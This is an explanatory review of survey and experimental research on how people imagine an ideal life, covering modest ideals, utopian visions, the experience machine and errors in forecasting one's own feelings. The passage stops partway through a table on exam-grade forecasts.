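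If people's visions of an ideal life reflect what they lack, part of the vision should change once the shortage ends. Easterlin went further and argued that economic growth raises people's aspirations along with their incomes, which cancels the expected gain in happiness. Cantril's respondents could describe only what they hoped for in their circumstances at the time. A man who hoped for a house in 1960 might have owned one by 1970 and hoped for a bigger one.

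People's answers also depended on whether the interviewer asked about their own future or their nation's. When asked about their own lives, at most 15 percent of people in any of the 12 countries named a political hope, and at most 14 percent named a social one. When Cantril asked about hopes for the nation, the answers included honest government, freedom, law and order, and national unity, according to the World Database of Happiness. A researcher who used only the personal question would therefore underestimate how much people cared about living in a free country.

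### How much of a good thing

Cantril learned what people wanted but not how much of it would be enough. Hornsey, Bain and colleagues (2018) asked this directly in *How much is enough in a perfect world*. They were testing what they call the maximization principle, the assumption that people would choose the highest possible level of any good thing if there were no practical limits.

In one study, 2,392 people in Australia, Chile, China, Hong Kong, India, Japan, Peru, Russia and the United States chose their ideal levels of health, individual freedom, happiness, pleasure and self-esteem on scales from 0 (none) to 100 (maximum). They also chose an ideal IQ and an ideal lifespan. In a second study, the same researchers put similar questions to 6,239 people in 27 countries.

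Most people did not ask for the maximum. The Association for Psychological Science's *Around the World, People Have Surprisingly Modest Notions of the Ideal Life* puts the typical ideal on the personal scales at about 70 to 80. Health was a partial exception, since many more people wanted maximum health than maximum happiness. The median ideal IQ was about 130, which is above the scores of roughly 98 percent of people but well short of genius. On average, people wanted to live to 90. When the researchers asked them to imagine a pill that guaranteed eternal youth, the median rose only to 120.

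People chose even lower levels of all seven personal goods in what Hornsey and colleagues call holistic cultures, where people tend to emphasize contradiction, change and context. The researchers put China, Hong Kong, India and Japan in this group because of the influence of traditions such as Buddhism, Hinduism and Taoism. In these traditions opposites often depend on each other, so someone might doubt that it is coherent to want happiness without any sorrow.

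Collectivism, or putting the group before the individual, is also common in much of Asia, but it probably doesn't explain the difference. The second study included the Philippines and Indonesia, which the researchers class as collectivist but not holistic, and people there chose levels similar to those in the other non-holistic countries.

Hornsey and colleagues also asked about the ideal society, and here holistic and other cultures did not differ. Kashima and Fernando, in *Utopia and Ideology in Cultural Dynamics*, list the traits that people rated: friendliness, morality, equality of opportunity, ambition, crime, freedom, creativity, technological advancement and national security. National averages ranged from about 61 in South Korea to 84 in Mexico, but these differences did not depend on whether a culture was holistic.

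Hornsey and colleagues had predicted that people would set limits only on their ideals for themselves, not on their ideals for society. A plausible reason is that the idea of balance applies more naturally to one person's experience. Someone may think that a life needs some grief in it, or that high self-esteem makes a person tiresome to others, without thinking that a country needs some crime for people to appreciate honesty. Much of the restraint may also be for other people's benefit. A person who asks for less pleasure for herself may be leaving room for her family, but nobody obviously gains if she asks for a less moral society. These explanations are guesses, since the ratings don't include anyone's reasons.

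The ratings of the ideal society are also evidence against the explanation that personal ideals looked modest in the holistic countries because more people there avoid the ends of rating scales. That habit should have lowered their ratings of the ideal society too, and it didn't. The gap in personal ideals also appeared for IQ and lifespan, where people did not answer on a scale from 0 to 100.

Krys, Kostoula and colleagues (2024), in *Happiness Maximization Is a WEIRD Way of Living*, found a different cultural divide, between countries that are more and less WEIRD (Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic). They analyzed two data sets that together cover 61 countries. People completed a standard life satisfaction questionnaire twice, once for themselves and once as they thought "the ideal or perfect person" would. In the larger data set, with nearly 13,000 people in 49 countries,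 97 percent thought the ideal was to be at least a little happy, but only about 15 percent chose the maximum. About a quarter were below the top of the scale but did not want to be happier. People in WEIRDer countries set a higher ideal, even after the researchers adjusted for how satisfied people there actually were. Latin Americans, for example, were about as satisfied with their lives as northwestern Europeans but set a lower ideal.

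These people may not have been describing a life they wanted. A Japanese respondent who prizes constant self-improvement might think a perfect person is never quite content with himself, and so give him a middling score for satisfaction while hoping to be very satisfied herself.

### What an ideal life costs

Money is a good test of the maximization principle because it has no natural upper limit and can be exchanged for most other things. Bain and Bongiorno (2022), in *Evidence from 33 countries challenges the assumption of unlimited wants*, asked 7,860 people on six continents to imagine their "absolutely ideal life" and say how much money they would want in it.

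People answered by choosing a prize in an imaginary lottery. Cosmos' *Who wants to be a billionaire* lists the eight options, which rose tenfold each time from $10,000 to $100 billion. The researchers write in Property Chronicle that they told people the odds were the same for every prize, so a cautious person had no reason to choose a smaller prize for a better chance of winning. Because the money came by luck, people also did not have to think about what they would have to do to earn it. If people's wants are unlimited, everyone should have chosen the top prize, which would have made the winner the richest person in the world at the time.

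Only a minority of people in each country wanted the top prize, ranging from 8 to 39 percent. In 86 percent of the countries, most people chose $10 million or less, and in some countries most chose $1 million or less. People who wanted the top prize tended to be younger, to live in cities and to care more about power, success and independence. They were more common in countries that are collectivist and accept large differences in power, but a country's level of economic development made no difference. The University of Exeter's *Who wants to be a billionaire* reports that Indonesia had the most people who wanted the top prize, and that China had few even though its culture would have predicted many.

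Although $10 million is a tiny fraction of the $100 billion on offer, spread over fifty years it comes to $200,000 a year, far more than most people will ever earn. A million comes to $20,000 a year, which is tight in London but comfortable in Kampala. The options also rose in tenfold steps, so someone whose ideal life would cost $30 million had to choose between $10 million and $100 million. Even so, the results contradict the claim that everyone always wants more, because most people did not choose the $100 billion, which was available on the same terms.

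The motives behind these choices are harder to infer. Someone could take the top prize of $100 billion out of greed or to wipe out a disease. Another person might take $10 million because she expects a larger fortune to attract kidnappers and begging letters or spoil her children, not because $10 million would buy everything she wants.

Bain's *Is modern economics built on a lie* reports that economists raised a different objection, citing later work by Easterlin on a long-running American survey. The survey listed ten goods, such as a second car, a vacation home and travel abroad, and asked people which they had and which they wanted. Easterlin found that as incomes rose, people went on wanting about two more goods than they owned. If wants work this way, someone who asks for $10 million is sincere but will ask for more once she has it.

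Bain and Bongiorno, in *Are people's economic wants insatiable*, reanalyzed the same survey using all 11,865 respondents. They say Easterlin had used selected groups. They found that people with higher incomes had fewer unfulfilled wants, and that a substantial share of people had none. Reviewers fairly objected that someone who owned all ten goods on the survey's list could still want things that weren't on it. Bain answers that the survey also asked whether people wanted a lot of money, or a job that paid much better than average, and only about half said yes to either.

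Bain is defending his own work here, and by his account journals have resisted publishing the reanalysis. His criticism of Easterlin's selective samples sounds serious, but comparing richer people with poorer ones can't show how one person's wants change as she gets richer. People who want little may differ from the start in ways that also affect what they earn. Settling the question would require following the same people as their incomes changed. Nobody won anything in the lottery study, so the answers reflect what people think would be enough.

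### Which society

Trait ratings don't show what sort of place people have in mind. Two people could both give freedom and friendliness an 80 while one imagines a farming village and the other a city in orbit.

Kashima and Fernando start from the historian J. C. Davis, who sorted English utopian writing of the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries by how each author dealt with people wanting more than there is. In Cockaygne, named after a medieval poem in which roasted geese fly into people's mouths, there is enough of everything. In Arcadia, both nature's supply and people's wants are moderate. The citizens of a Moral Commonwealth control their own desires. In other types, a god or well-designed institutions solve the problem. Kashima and Fernando add science to these solutions.

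Kashima and Fernando also describe a study in which American online workers read about two modern versions of utopia. The Sci-Fi utopia was "prosperous and everyone has access to material wealth", while the Green utopia had "just enough to share so that nobody lives in poverty". Readers rated the Green utopia as warmer, fairer, freer, more peaceful and more democratic. Kashima and Fernando take this as a sign that people do not necessarily want to maximize material wealth. The ratings are rather weak evidence for that, because a description that mentions sharing already sounds warm, and people can think a society is warm and peaceful without wanting to live in it.

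Fernando, Burden and colleagues (2023), in *Profiles of an Ideal Society*, looked for the visions that ordinary people hold in Australia, China, the United Kingdom and the United States. A majority of the people they sampled shared one of four:

- a Modern Green utopia;
- a Primitivist utopia;
- a Futurist utopia;
- a Religious utopia.

The Primitivist vision is close to Arcadia and involves a return to nature. In a Green utopia, in Kashima and Fernando's sense, people keep a moderate amount of modern technology and try to make it environmentally friendly. The Futurist vision is based on hopes for science. All four visions appeared across the four countries, though some were more common in one country than in another, and a minority of people held none of them.

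Fernando and colleagues describe this as a cross-cultural convergence that could give people common ground. Remarkably, people in China and Britain imagine the same few utopias, but they don't all want the same one. A Futurist in Shanghai may have more in common with a Futurist in Leeds than either has with a Primitivist neighbour, and whoever governs Leeds still has to decide whether to build a laboratory or let the woods grow back. The four groups could perhaps live in separate regions, but only if the Religious and Green visions don't extend to everyone else.

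How much agreement a researcher finds also depends on how many options people are given. *Long-term Future Expectations and Collective Hope* (Krafft, Chukwuorji and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 10,665 people in 12 countries in November 2019. It described two futures, a competitive and individualistic society and a sustainable and communal one, and asked how desirable each was. An overwhelming majority preferred the sustainable one. That majority could include Primitivists, Modern Greens and many religious people, whose disagreements with each other the survey would not show. Some respondents may also have preferred the competitive society but been reluctant to say so because it sounds selfish.

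### Considered values or a lack of imagination?

People have interpreted the modest answers in these surveys in opposite ways. Hornsey thinks people have "complex, blended notions of perfection" that leave room for darker experiences. *A Failure of the Imagination when it comes to Human Longevity*, a post on Fight Aging!, a website that campaigns for longer lives, attributes the lifespan answers to a lack of imagination.

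Some survey evidence suggests that people form their ideals by taking the life around them and adding a bit. The average ideal lifespan of 90 is only a little above what people in rich countries can already expect. With the youth pill, the median rises to 120, about the longest anyone has lived, so half of the respondents chose a lifespan at or below the existing record. A longevity campaigner would say that people who had really taken in the offer of permanent youth would have given answers spread over centuries. Krys and colleagues also found that countries with more satisfied citizens set higher ideals, with correlations of 0.68 and 0.83 in their two data sets. That fits the same pattern, but it could equally be that people who care more about satisfaction arrange their lives and countries to get more of it.

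However, people did not add the same bit to everything. Many more of them wanted maximum health than maximum happiness, as one would expect if they had thought about the difference. Perfect health has no drawbacks, but a person with maximum happiness at all times would presumably be happy even while grieving. If people understood the scale this way, 75 was their estimate of how much happiness a good life contains, rather than a modest request. Similarly, anyone who imagines absolute freedom will soon imagine what other people might do with it. And the lottery question listed $100 billion as an option, so people didn't have to come up with the sum themselves, though they still had to imagine what they would do with it.

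The lifespan question is harder to defend in this way because the pill removes the most obvious drawback of a long life, though it may leave others. A woman who assumes that only she gets the pill would expect to outlive her husband, her friends and eventually her children, so 120 might be a thoughtful answer. If the researchers had specified that everyone she loves would get the pill too, she might have said 500. Her answer would then depend on a detail she had to fill in for herself.

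Some respondents have also probably not reached a considered view by the time they finish a questionnaire. In *Utopianism and politics*, Fernando, Jacobs and colleagues examined seven data sets collected in the United States and Australia between 2015 and 2023 and found that people differ in how much they think about ideal societies. In the United States, people at the liberal and conservative ends did so somewhat more than those in the center. A survey of the general public therefore probably mixes long-held visions with ones made up on the spot, and the averages give both the same weight. The cultural differences don't help to separate them, because someone in Kyoto who says that joy needs sorrow may have worked it out for herself or may have heard it so often as a child that no alternative occurs to her.

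A better check would be to ask the same people again later. Suppose a man of forty says that he would ideally live to 90. At 89 he is in good health, his wife is alive and he has just planted some pear trees. If he is still content to die at 90, his answer at forty was a real limit on what he wanted. If he wants another ten years, and at 99 wants more again, his answer was only a guess about when life would stop being pleasant.

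## Experiments on how the question changes the ideal

Following a man from age 40 to 89 to test what he said about his ideal lifespan would take decades. Researchers can get evidence sooner by asking similar people a question in several forms at about the same time. If people have a settled ideal and simply report it, an incidental change, such as a picture beside the question, should make little difference to their answers. If the answers change a lot, people may be forming an ideal on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind.

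Someone can answer "What would make you happiest?" and "What would be best for you?" differently without being inconsistent, because they are different questions. So for each experiment, it matters whether the researchers changed only how they presented the question or also what they were asking about.

### The picture of a ladder

Cantril's ladder is still one of the most common ways to measure life satisfaction. The polling company Gallup has put it to more than 2.5 million people since 2005, and the *World Happiness Report* bases its country rankings on their answers. In the current wording, the top is "the best possible life for you". As Lund University reports, August Nilsson, a doctoral student there, and his colleagues tested how about 1,500 British adults interpret the question. They used five versions:

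- the standard question with the ladder;
- the same question without the ladder, but still with a "bottom" and a "top";
- a plain scale from 0 to 10, with 10 as the best possible life;
- a plain scale with 10 as the happiest possible life;
- a plain scale with 10 as the most harmonious life.

After answering, people wrote five short descriptions of what the upper end of the scale meant to them. With the standard ladder, about 17 percent of their words concerned power or money. That fell to 11 percent without the ladder, 7 percent when the words "bottom" and "top" were also removed, and 5 percent when people thought about harmony. With the ladder, people described money in terms like "wealthy" and "upper class", but without it they wrote more about financial security. The natural explanation is that a ladder makes people think of standing above others.

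The percentages are a crude measure because they come from counting words on fixed lists, which include words as ordinary as "own" and "order". The researchers also trained a statistical model to predict from the descriptions which version of the question a person had seen. Given one description from someone who had seen the ladder and one from someone who had seen the same question without it, the model would correctly identify which was which about 62 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. For the ladder and harmony questions, the figure was 85 percent. Asking about harmony therefore changed the descriptions much more than removing the picture of the ladder, which had a modest effect.

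The researchers ran the ladder and no-ladder versions on one evening in February 2022 and the other three a month later, so they randomly assigned people to versions only within each month. People seem unlikely to have cared less about money in March than in February, but the comparison between the first two versions is the most reliable.

When people who saw the ladder were asked which level they would prefer, fewer than a third chose the top, and the average choice was 8.4. This is odd, because nothing can be better for a person than the best possible life for her. Someone who prefers step 8 must be reading the top as something else, perhaps as great wealth that would leave her less time with her family. Removing the ladder raised the average to 8.9. But most people still chose a level below the top in every version of the question, including those where the top was the happiest or the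 most harmonious life, and the researchers have no clear explanation for this. The modest ideals that Hornsey and colleagues found are therefore probably not just a product of a misleading ladder image.

The ladder could not have influenced Cantril's own list of hopes, because he asked people to describe their best life before he showed it to them.

### Starting from inside the machine

A person's current life may influence her ideal more than any picture does. The best-known test of this grew out of a thought experiment in *The Experience Machine*, where the American philosopher Nozick (1974) asks whether readers should plug in for life to a machine that could give them any experience they desired. They would float in a tank with electrodes attached to their brains, and it would seem to them that they were writing a great novel or making a friend.

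Nozick expected people to refuse to plug into the experience machine. Many philosophers have treated this refusal as decisive against hedonism, the view that only pleasure and pain make a life go well or badly for the person living it. The refusal also bears on people's stated visions of an ideal future. A bookkeeper might dream of friends, a garden and the cello, and the machine could give her the experience of all three. If she would refuse it, she wanted the friends to exist as well as the experience of having them.

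*Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (Weijers, 2013) reports that 66 of 79 first-year students preferred reality when Dan Weijers asked them Nozick's question. But these students all believed they were already living in reality. In a study published in 2010, Felipe De Brigard reversed the question. He asked undergraduates to imagine learning that their entire lives had been a simulation and that they could now unplug, according to The Chronicle of Higher Education.

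When De Brigard told students nothing about their real lives, 54 percent chose reality. That fell to 13 percent when he told them they were really in a maximum-security prison, and was 50 percent when he told them they were really multimillionaire artists in Monaco. The Monaco result is the most surprising, because half the students turned down a life that was both real and luxurious. De Brigard concluded that people are attached to the life they have, virtual or not, and that Nozick's readers were showing status quo bias rather than a love of reality. In *Reality Doesn't Matter* (2025), he still defends this explanation and adds that risk aversion may play a part.

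The groups were small. Three of 24 students chose reality in the prison version, and if the other groups were about the same size, the gap between 54 and 50 percent is one student. De Brigard also did not ask any of his students Nozick's original question. The best available comparison is Weijers's 84 percent, which comes from different students and a differently worded scenario, though those differences probably don't explain the whole drop to about half.

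However, the philosopher Basil Smith argued that De Brigard's students were holding on to particular things they valued, such as the people they knew, and not just to a familiar routine. If a woman would rather keep her simulated husband than start again among real strangers in Monaco, she is not obviously making a mistake.

Weijers later tested how much relationships matter, using two scenarios described in *There's No Place Like Home* (2019). He offered 140 Americans a permanent place in a machine where they would meet improved versions of their favorite people, and 42 percent thought they should accept. He made the same offer to another 101 people, but added that their family and friends had all entered machines of their own and would be out of reach whatever they decided. Of this group, 68 percent thought they should accept. Much of people's apparent attachment to reality therefore seems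 to be attachment to the people in it. But the second scenario also implied that everyone they trusted had judged the machine worth entering, and some may have accepted for that reason.

### How much is status quo bias?

Weijers's earlier study gives a rough way to separate the influences. He changed Nozick's scenario in stages and gave each version to different students.

| Version | Chose the machine |
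|---|---|
| Nozick's original | 16% |
| The same choice, rewritten to remove distractions | about 32% |
| The choice for a stranger | about 44% |
| The choice for a stranger who has already spent half his life in the machine | about 55% |

Only the last change removes the status quo directly, since the stranger, Boris, has no single familiar life to preserve. It accounts for about 12 of the roughly 40 points. Deciding for a stranger may also weaken people's attachment to their own lives, so status quo bias could account for up to 24. Removing distractions produced the largest single change. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* notes that about a third of the students who refused Nozick's original machine gave reasons that ignored its terms, such as worrying that it would break down.

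Almost half of the students wanted reality for Boris, even though nearly all of his most enjoyable experiences had happened in the machine. Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, suspected that many of the others valued reality too but valued Boris's pleasure more. He rewrote the story so that Boris would be equally happy either way, and 73 of 81 people chose reality for him.

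The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that Rowland undermined this result by not letting people answer that the two lives were equally good. But Rowland did ask them to explain their choices, and only one of the 73 said that it made no difference. That seems to answer the objection adequately on whether people care about reality at all, but it doesn't show how much they care. Someone who would give up one pleasant afternoon for a real life gives the same answer as someone who would give up ten years of pleasure.

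People's yes-or-no answers about the experience machine are less stable than the values behind them. Löhr (2018), in *The experience machine and the expertise defense*, notes that some people who refuse the machine for themselves would still advise a stranger to enter it permanently. He found philosophers only slightly more consistent than other people. Among those who chose reality, 46 percent of the philosophers and 39 percent of the laypeople had misread or resisted the terms of the story, including one philosopher who objected that his girlfriend would be sad.

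Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven replaced the machine in Nozick's story with a pill. In their short version of the original story, 29 percent of people chose pleasure, compared with 53 percent when they were offered the pill. Someone who takes the pill still sees the real world and talks to her real friends, so she gives up much less than someone who enters the machine. The higher figure therefore doesn't necessarily mean that people had been reacting to the equipment, although a pill is more familiar than a tank with electrodes. As with the question about harmony, people were answering a different question, so their different answer is no sign of an unstable ideal.

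Weijers defines status quo bias as an inappropriate preference for things to stay the same. An experiment can detect the preference, but whether it is inappropriate depends on what people want to keep and why. Researchers could still use De Brigard's method to test an ordinary vision of an ideal future. They could ask a bookkeeper with a job whether she would ideally stop working, and ask a similar woman who has already stopped whether she would ideally go back. If both favor the life without work, the ideal doesn't depend on where they start. If each prefers her present life, neither answer is much evidence about which life is better.

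### Next month or ten years from now

Kivetz and Tyler (2007) found that thinking about the distant future brings out people's idealistic aims, while thinking about the near future brings out their practical ones. If an interviewer asks the bookkeeper about her life in ten years, she may talk about independence and music. If he asks about next month, she may talk about her pension and who would do the payroll. The time frame may change which considerations come to mind, whereas in Beshears and colleagues' model of timing only the weights given to them change.

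Questions about an ideal future nearly always encourage people to take a distant perspective, so their answers probably lean towards principles. This could help people say what they care about without worrying about this month's bills, but their answers may also leave out things that the ideal life depends on. An interviewer could ask the bookkeeper to describe her ideal life in ten years, and then an ideal Tuesday next month. If the cello appears only in the first description, he could ask what is stopping her from playing it now.

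### Choosing between bundles

People may also give the answer that they think sounds best. Populace, an American think tank, tries to avoid this problem by comparing what Americans say they want for their own lives and for their country with what they choose in a trade-off task. In this kind of task, people repeatedly choose between two bundles of attributes, with different combinations each time. Researchers then estimate from the choices how much each attribute adds to a bundle's appeal.

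Suppose a man says he doesn't care whether other people admire him. He is offered a life with admiration and $50,000 a year, or one with $52,000 but no admiration, and he picks the first. When the second life pays $58,000, he picks that one instead. His choices imply that admiration is worth between $2,000 and $8,000 a year to him, though he never has to admit to wanting it. If the lives also differ in free time, health and location, an observer can't easily tell from a single choice what he was after.

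The task makes people choose between things they value, which they don't have to do when they describe an ideal in their own words. But nobody receives the life they pick, so the choices are still stated preferences. The results also depend on the design. If incomes vary by only $2,000, money will seem unimportant, and an attribute the researchers leave out can't receive any weight. If people's choices differ from their direct answers, that doesn't prove they were hiding something. The man may sincerely believe he doesn't care about admiration, or he may think he shouldn't and be trying to care less.

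### Describing a whole world

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, wanted to know whether any description of a utopia has broad appeal. He collected descriptions from existing writing, much of it fiction, and wrote some himself. He asked several hundred people online to rate the most promising ones. He reports in *Why Describing Utopia Goes Badly* that none averaged as high as 4 on a 5-point scale.

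The winning description began "Everything is set up to give people freedom." People can do whatever they want as long as they don't interfere with anyone else, and technology has made everyone rich enough to afford whatever they want. Karnofsky had not expected it to win, because his respondents overwhelmingly identified with the political left. A utopia he had written around government did very badly. The winning description ends by saying that everyone is happy and has strong friendships, which would improve the score of almost any society. But a version without that ending still came third, so the freedom probably had some appeal of its own.

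Karnofsky thinks utopias tend to sound dull, homogeneous and alien. They sound dull because they leave out conflict, and people get much of their satisfaction, humor and friendship from dealing with it. They sound homogeneous because a writer who describes daily life in detail has to pick one way of living, which suits only some people and starts to sound totalitarian when imposed on everybody. They sound alien because people value many things about their present lives that they couldn't list, so an invented world always seems to lack something.

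Karnofsky's example is *Walden Two*, B. F. Skinner's novel about a planned community where people work four hours a day and spend the rest of their time on art, science and sport. He grants that nearly every sentence in a summary of it sounds like an improvement. Yet when he pictures the place, he sees fake smiles and people playing tennis without much enthusiasm.

The freedom utopia avoids this by not describing daily life, so readers can imagine whatever they like. Karnofsky admits that this also makes it hard to picture. The lack of detail makes its high rating as hard to interpret as the trait ratings in Hornsey and colleagues' survey.

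Karnofsky's remedy, in *Visualizing Utopia*, is to describe a series of worlds that move gradually away from the present. The first is today's world without cancer. Readers can also remove other things they consider plainly bad, such as hunger. In a more ambitious world, nobody has to work for food or medical care, and people compete to make elaborate art and games. They still have careers, jealousies and disappointments. Further along, meditation has made nearly everyone much calmer. At the far end, everyone feels constant pleasure, which Karnofsky expects most readers to dislike. He hopes each reader will find a world in the series that she would be happy with, even if no single world satisfies everyone.

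### Bad worlds or bad descriptions?

Karnofsky blames the descriptions. In his survey, single features scored much higher than whole societies. "No one goes hungry", "there is no violent conflict" and an absence of racial and gender discrimination all scored at least 4.5. This fits his explanation, but there is another. A reader who rates "no one goes hungry" can imagine her own street, job and family in a world without hunger. A full description has to specify who raises the children and who owns the houses, and people disagree about those things, so they may understand the description and still not want to live there.

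A society would average 3.5 if half the readers rated it 5 and the other half rated it 2, but it could also average 3.5 if everyone found it mildly pleasant. Split ratings would suggest that the society suits some people and not others, while uniformly mild ratings might mean that nobody could picture it. The averages don't distinguish these cases, so Karnofsky would need the spread of the ratings and preferably people's reasons.

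Karnofsky also points out that today's world would probably sound horrible to most people who lived a thousand years ago, though he thinks it is much better than theirs. If so, a bad first impression is weak evidence against a future. But the people who judge today's world to be better grew up in it, and they might have been just as loyal to a different one. The argument is strong for the fall in child deaths, which medieval parents would have welcomed too. It is weaker for changes in sexual customs, another of his examples, because people's standards changed along with their behavior.

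Describing a utopia in steps could help people understand it, but it could also make them accept changes that they would reject if they saw them all at once. To test this, researchers could describe the same final world to everyone, in steps to half and all at once to the rest, and then ask everyone to rate it and describe an ordinary day there. If people who went through the steps gave higher ratings and also described the day more accurately, their higher ratings would deserve more trust. Researchers could also borrow De Brigard's reversal by asking people to imagine that they had grown up with a four-hour working day and no cancer, and then asking whether they would trade that world for today's.

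## How well people predict their own feelings

To find out whether the life a person describes would feel the way she expects, researchers have to record her forecast, wait until she is living through what she forecast, and then ask how she feels. An interviewer can't find this out by rewording the question. Psychologists have run such studies since the 1990s, mostly with events that have a known date, such as exams, football matches and elections.

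In a typical study, people imagine an event, such as their candidate winning, and rate how happy they expect to feel some days or months afterwards. Once the event has happened and that time has passed, they rate how happy they are, usually without any mention of the event. Some researchers avoid the wait by comparing forecasts from people who have not yet experienced the event with reports from other people who have, but this works only if the two groups are otherwise alike.

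These studies most often find an impact bias, a tendency to overestimate how strongly or how long an event will affect one's feelings. People are less happy than they predicted when they get what they hoped for, and less unhappy when they get what they dreaded.

### Tenure, break-ups and dormitories

In *Immune Neglect*, Gilbert, Pinel and colleagues (1998) asked assistant professors at the University of Texas to rate, from 1 to 7, how happy they would be if they got tenure, a permanent post, and if they were denied it, which usually means having to leave. The researchers also asked people who had already been through the decision there how happy they were.

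| First five years after the decision | Got tenure | Turned down |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast | 5.9 | 3.4 |
| Reported | 5.2 | 4.7 |

The assistant professors expected the decision to make a difference of 2.5 points. Among people who had been through it, the difference was 0.5 points, which is small enough to be due to chance. The assistant professors also expected the decision to matter much less in the second five years, and they were about right, so their mistake was about how soon they would get over a rejection.

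The two rows come from different people, and someone whose career collapsed after the rejection may be less likely to fill in a questionnaire about it. The same researchers' study of break-ups also compared different people. Students in relationships predicted they would score about 3.9 on the same scale two months after a break-up, while students who had been through one reported about 5.4, much the same as those still with their partners. But a happy couple has more to lose than one about to separate. Eastwick, Finkel and colleagues (2008) avoided this problem by following the same students from before a break-up to after it. These students also felt less distress than they had predicted, and the ones most in love made the largest errors.

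Dunn, Wilson and Gilbert (2003), in *Location, Location, Location*, studied a university where a lottery assigns first-year students to one of twelve houses for the rest of their degree. Because the assignment is random, students who get a good house are no happier to begin with than those who get a bad one. Before the draw, students expected the house to make a large difference to their happiness. A year later, those in houses they had dreaded were about as happy as those in houses they had wanted. *Accuracy and Artifact* (Levine, Lench and colleagues, 2012), an analysis of the whole field, put the overestimate at about one standard deviation (roughly the typical distance between one person and the average) in both of the 2003 paper's studies.

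In their forecasts, the students gave a lot of weight to location and architecture, which differ from house to house. They gave much less to their social life, which was likely to be similar everywhere because students enter the draw with a group of friends and stay together. People are prone to the same mistake when they describe an ideal future. A bookkeeper who pictures life without paid work describes what would change, such as having free mornings and playing the cello. She is unlikely to mention her marriage, her bad knee or her tendency to worry, because she would have them whether or not she worked.

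### Why the forecasts miss

Wilson, Wheatley and colleagues (2000) called this narrow attention *focalism* and tested it on college football fans. The fans overestimated how much a win or a loss would affect their happiness over the following days. They also overestimated how often they would think about the game, and this accounted for much of the error. The researchers had some fans first write down how much time they would spend over those days on activities such as classes, meals and seeing friends. These fans' forecasts were more moderate, though still too extreme.

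To illustrate the effect with invented numbers, suppose the bookkeeper feels 9 out of 10 whenever she remembers that she no longer has to work, and 6 the rest of the time. If she expects to think about it for half of her waking hours, she will forecast an average of 7.5. If she actually thinks about it for a tenth of them, her average will be 6.3. She predicted correctly how good the thought would feel, so the 1.2-point error comes entirely from overestimating how often she would have it.

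Schkade and Kahneman (1998) looked for the same error in how people judge whole places. In *Does Living in California Make People Happy?*, they surveyed 1,993 students in the Midwest and Southern California. Some students rated their own satisfaction with life. Others estimated how someone like themselves who lived in one of the two regions would answer. Students in the two regions were equally satisfied, but in both regions those who made estimates expected Californians to be more satisfied. Climate and cultural opportunities accounted for the expected difference. Californians did like their weather better, but weather had little to do with their overall satisfaction.

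Nobody in this study moved house, so it doesn't show what would happen to a student from Ohio who moved west. But it comes closer than the exam and football studies to the judgement people make when they describe an ideal future, because the students compared one whole life with another. They apparently based this comparison on the most visible difference between the two.

Another reason for the error is that people do not foresee how well they will cope. Gilbert and colleagues called this immune neglect, because people cope without noticing it, much as their immune systems work unnoticed. To test the idea, they had students apply for a job and then rejected them all. Some students were rejected by a single interviewer who asked questions of little relevance to the job, and others by a panel that asked sensible questions and had to reach a unanimous decision. The single interviewer's decision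 was much easier to explain away. Ten minutes later, the students rejected by the single interviewer felt better than those rejected by the panel, a difference the students had not predicted.

Gilbert and Ebert (2002) had students on a photography course make two prints and give one away. Some could change their minds over the next few days, and others had to decide for good. The students who could not change their minds later liked their print more, presumably because they had a reason to accept it. They did not expect this, and when other students could choose between the two arrangements, most wanted to be able to change their minds.

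When people describe an ideal future, immune neglect probably distorts their view of the alternative more than their view of the ideal. A bookkeeper whose ideal is a life of leisure may think ten more years in the office would be unbearable because she underestimates how well she would adjust to them. She could then overestimate how much she would gain from leisure, even if she predicted exactly how it would feel.

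People also project their present state onto their future selves. Read and van Leeuwen (1998) asked office workers in Amsterdam to choose a snack for delivery a week later, at a time of day when they would be either hungry or full. Among those who would be hungry at delivery, 78 percent chose an unhealthy snack if they were also hungry when they ordered, compared with 56 percent if they had recently eaten. Among those who would be full at delivery, the figures were 42 and 26 percent. The workers took their future hunger into account, but their present hunger also affected their orders, although it would be irrelevant a week later.

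Loewenstein, O'Donoghue and Rabin (2003) turned this into a formula in *Projection Bias in Predicting Future Utility*. In their model, a person's prediction lies somewhere between the truth about her future state and the truth about her present one:

predicted value = (1 − α) × value in the future state + α × value in the present state,

where α is between 0 and 1. At α = 0 she predicts perfectly, and at α = 1 she assumes that she will always feel as she does now. Suppose a free day is worth 9 to the bookkeeper when she is exhausted and 6 when she is rested. If someone asks her in the week she closes the annual accounts, and α is one half, she will predict that a free day in her rested future is worth ½(6) + ½(9) = 7.5. If someone asks her just after her summer holiday, she will say 6. Interviewers who want to know about ideal futures should perhaps not ask on a Friday afternoon.

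### Are researchers comparing two different questions?

Levine and colleagues agree that focalism is real, but they think the standard design makes the error look larger than it is. People first imagine an event and then read the question "In general, how happy will you feel?" They may take it to mean "How happy will you feel about this?" Later they read "In general, how happy are you feeling these days?" with no mention of the event, and they answer about their life as a whole. If so, part of what researchers count as forecasting error is a difference between the questions people answered.

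To test this, Levine and colleagues surveyed students three weeks before the 2008 US presidential election and again one to three days after it. The analysis covered 394 students who favored either Barack Obama or John McCain. Half forecast how happy they would feel in general if Obama won, and half forecast how happy they would feel about his winning. The wording made almost no difference. Obama supporters' forecasts averaged 7.4 and 7.5 on a scale from 1 to 9, and McCain supporters' averaged 3.0 and 3.1.

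The accuracy of the students' predictions depended heavily on which question they got after the election. When they rated how they felt in general, both camps had overestimated the effect, Obama's supporters by about half a standard deviation and McCain's by about one and a half. When they rated how they felt about the result, McCain's supporters were as unhappy as they had predicted, and Obama's were slightly happier than predicted.

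In a second experiment, Levine and colleagues asked other students what they thought the forecasting question meant. Depending on the options offered, 75 to 81 percent of those who read the "in general" version said it was about their feelings towards the election result.

The third experiment was about exam grades. Some students answered only the usual general question. Others first answered how happy they would feel about their grade and whether it would affect their overall mood, and then answered the general question. These students were unlikely to think the general question was asking about the grade again. The average ratings were as follows.

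| Grade received | Usual question: forecast | Usual question: reported | With extra questions: forecast | With extra questions: reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower than expected | 4.4 | 6.4 | 5.4 | 6.0 |
| As expected | 7.8 | 6.5 | 6.0 | 6.4 |
| Higher than expected | 8.3 | 6.6 | 6.8 | 5.4 |

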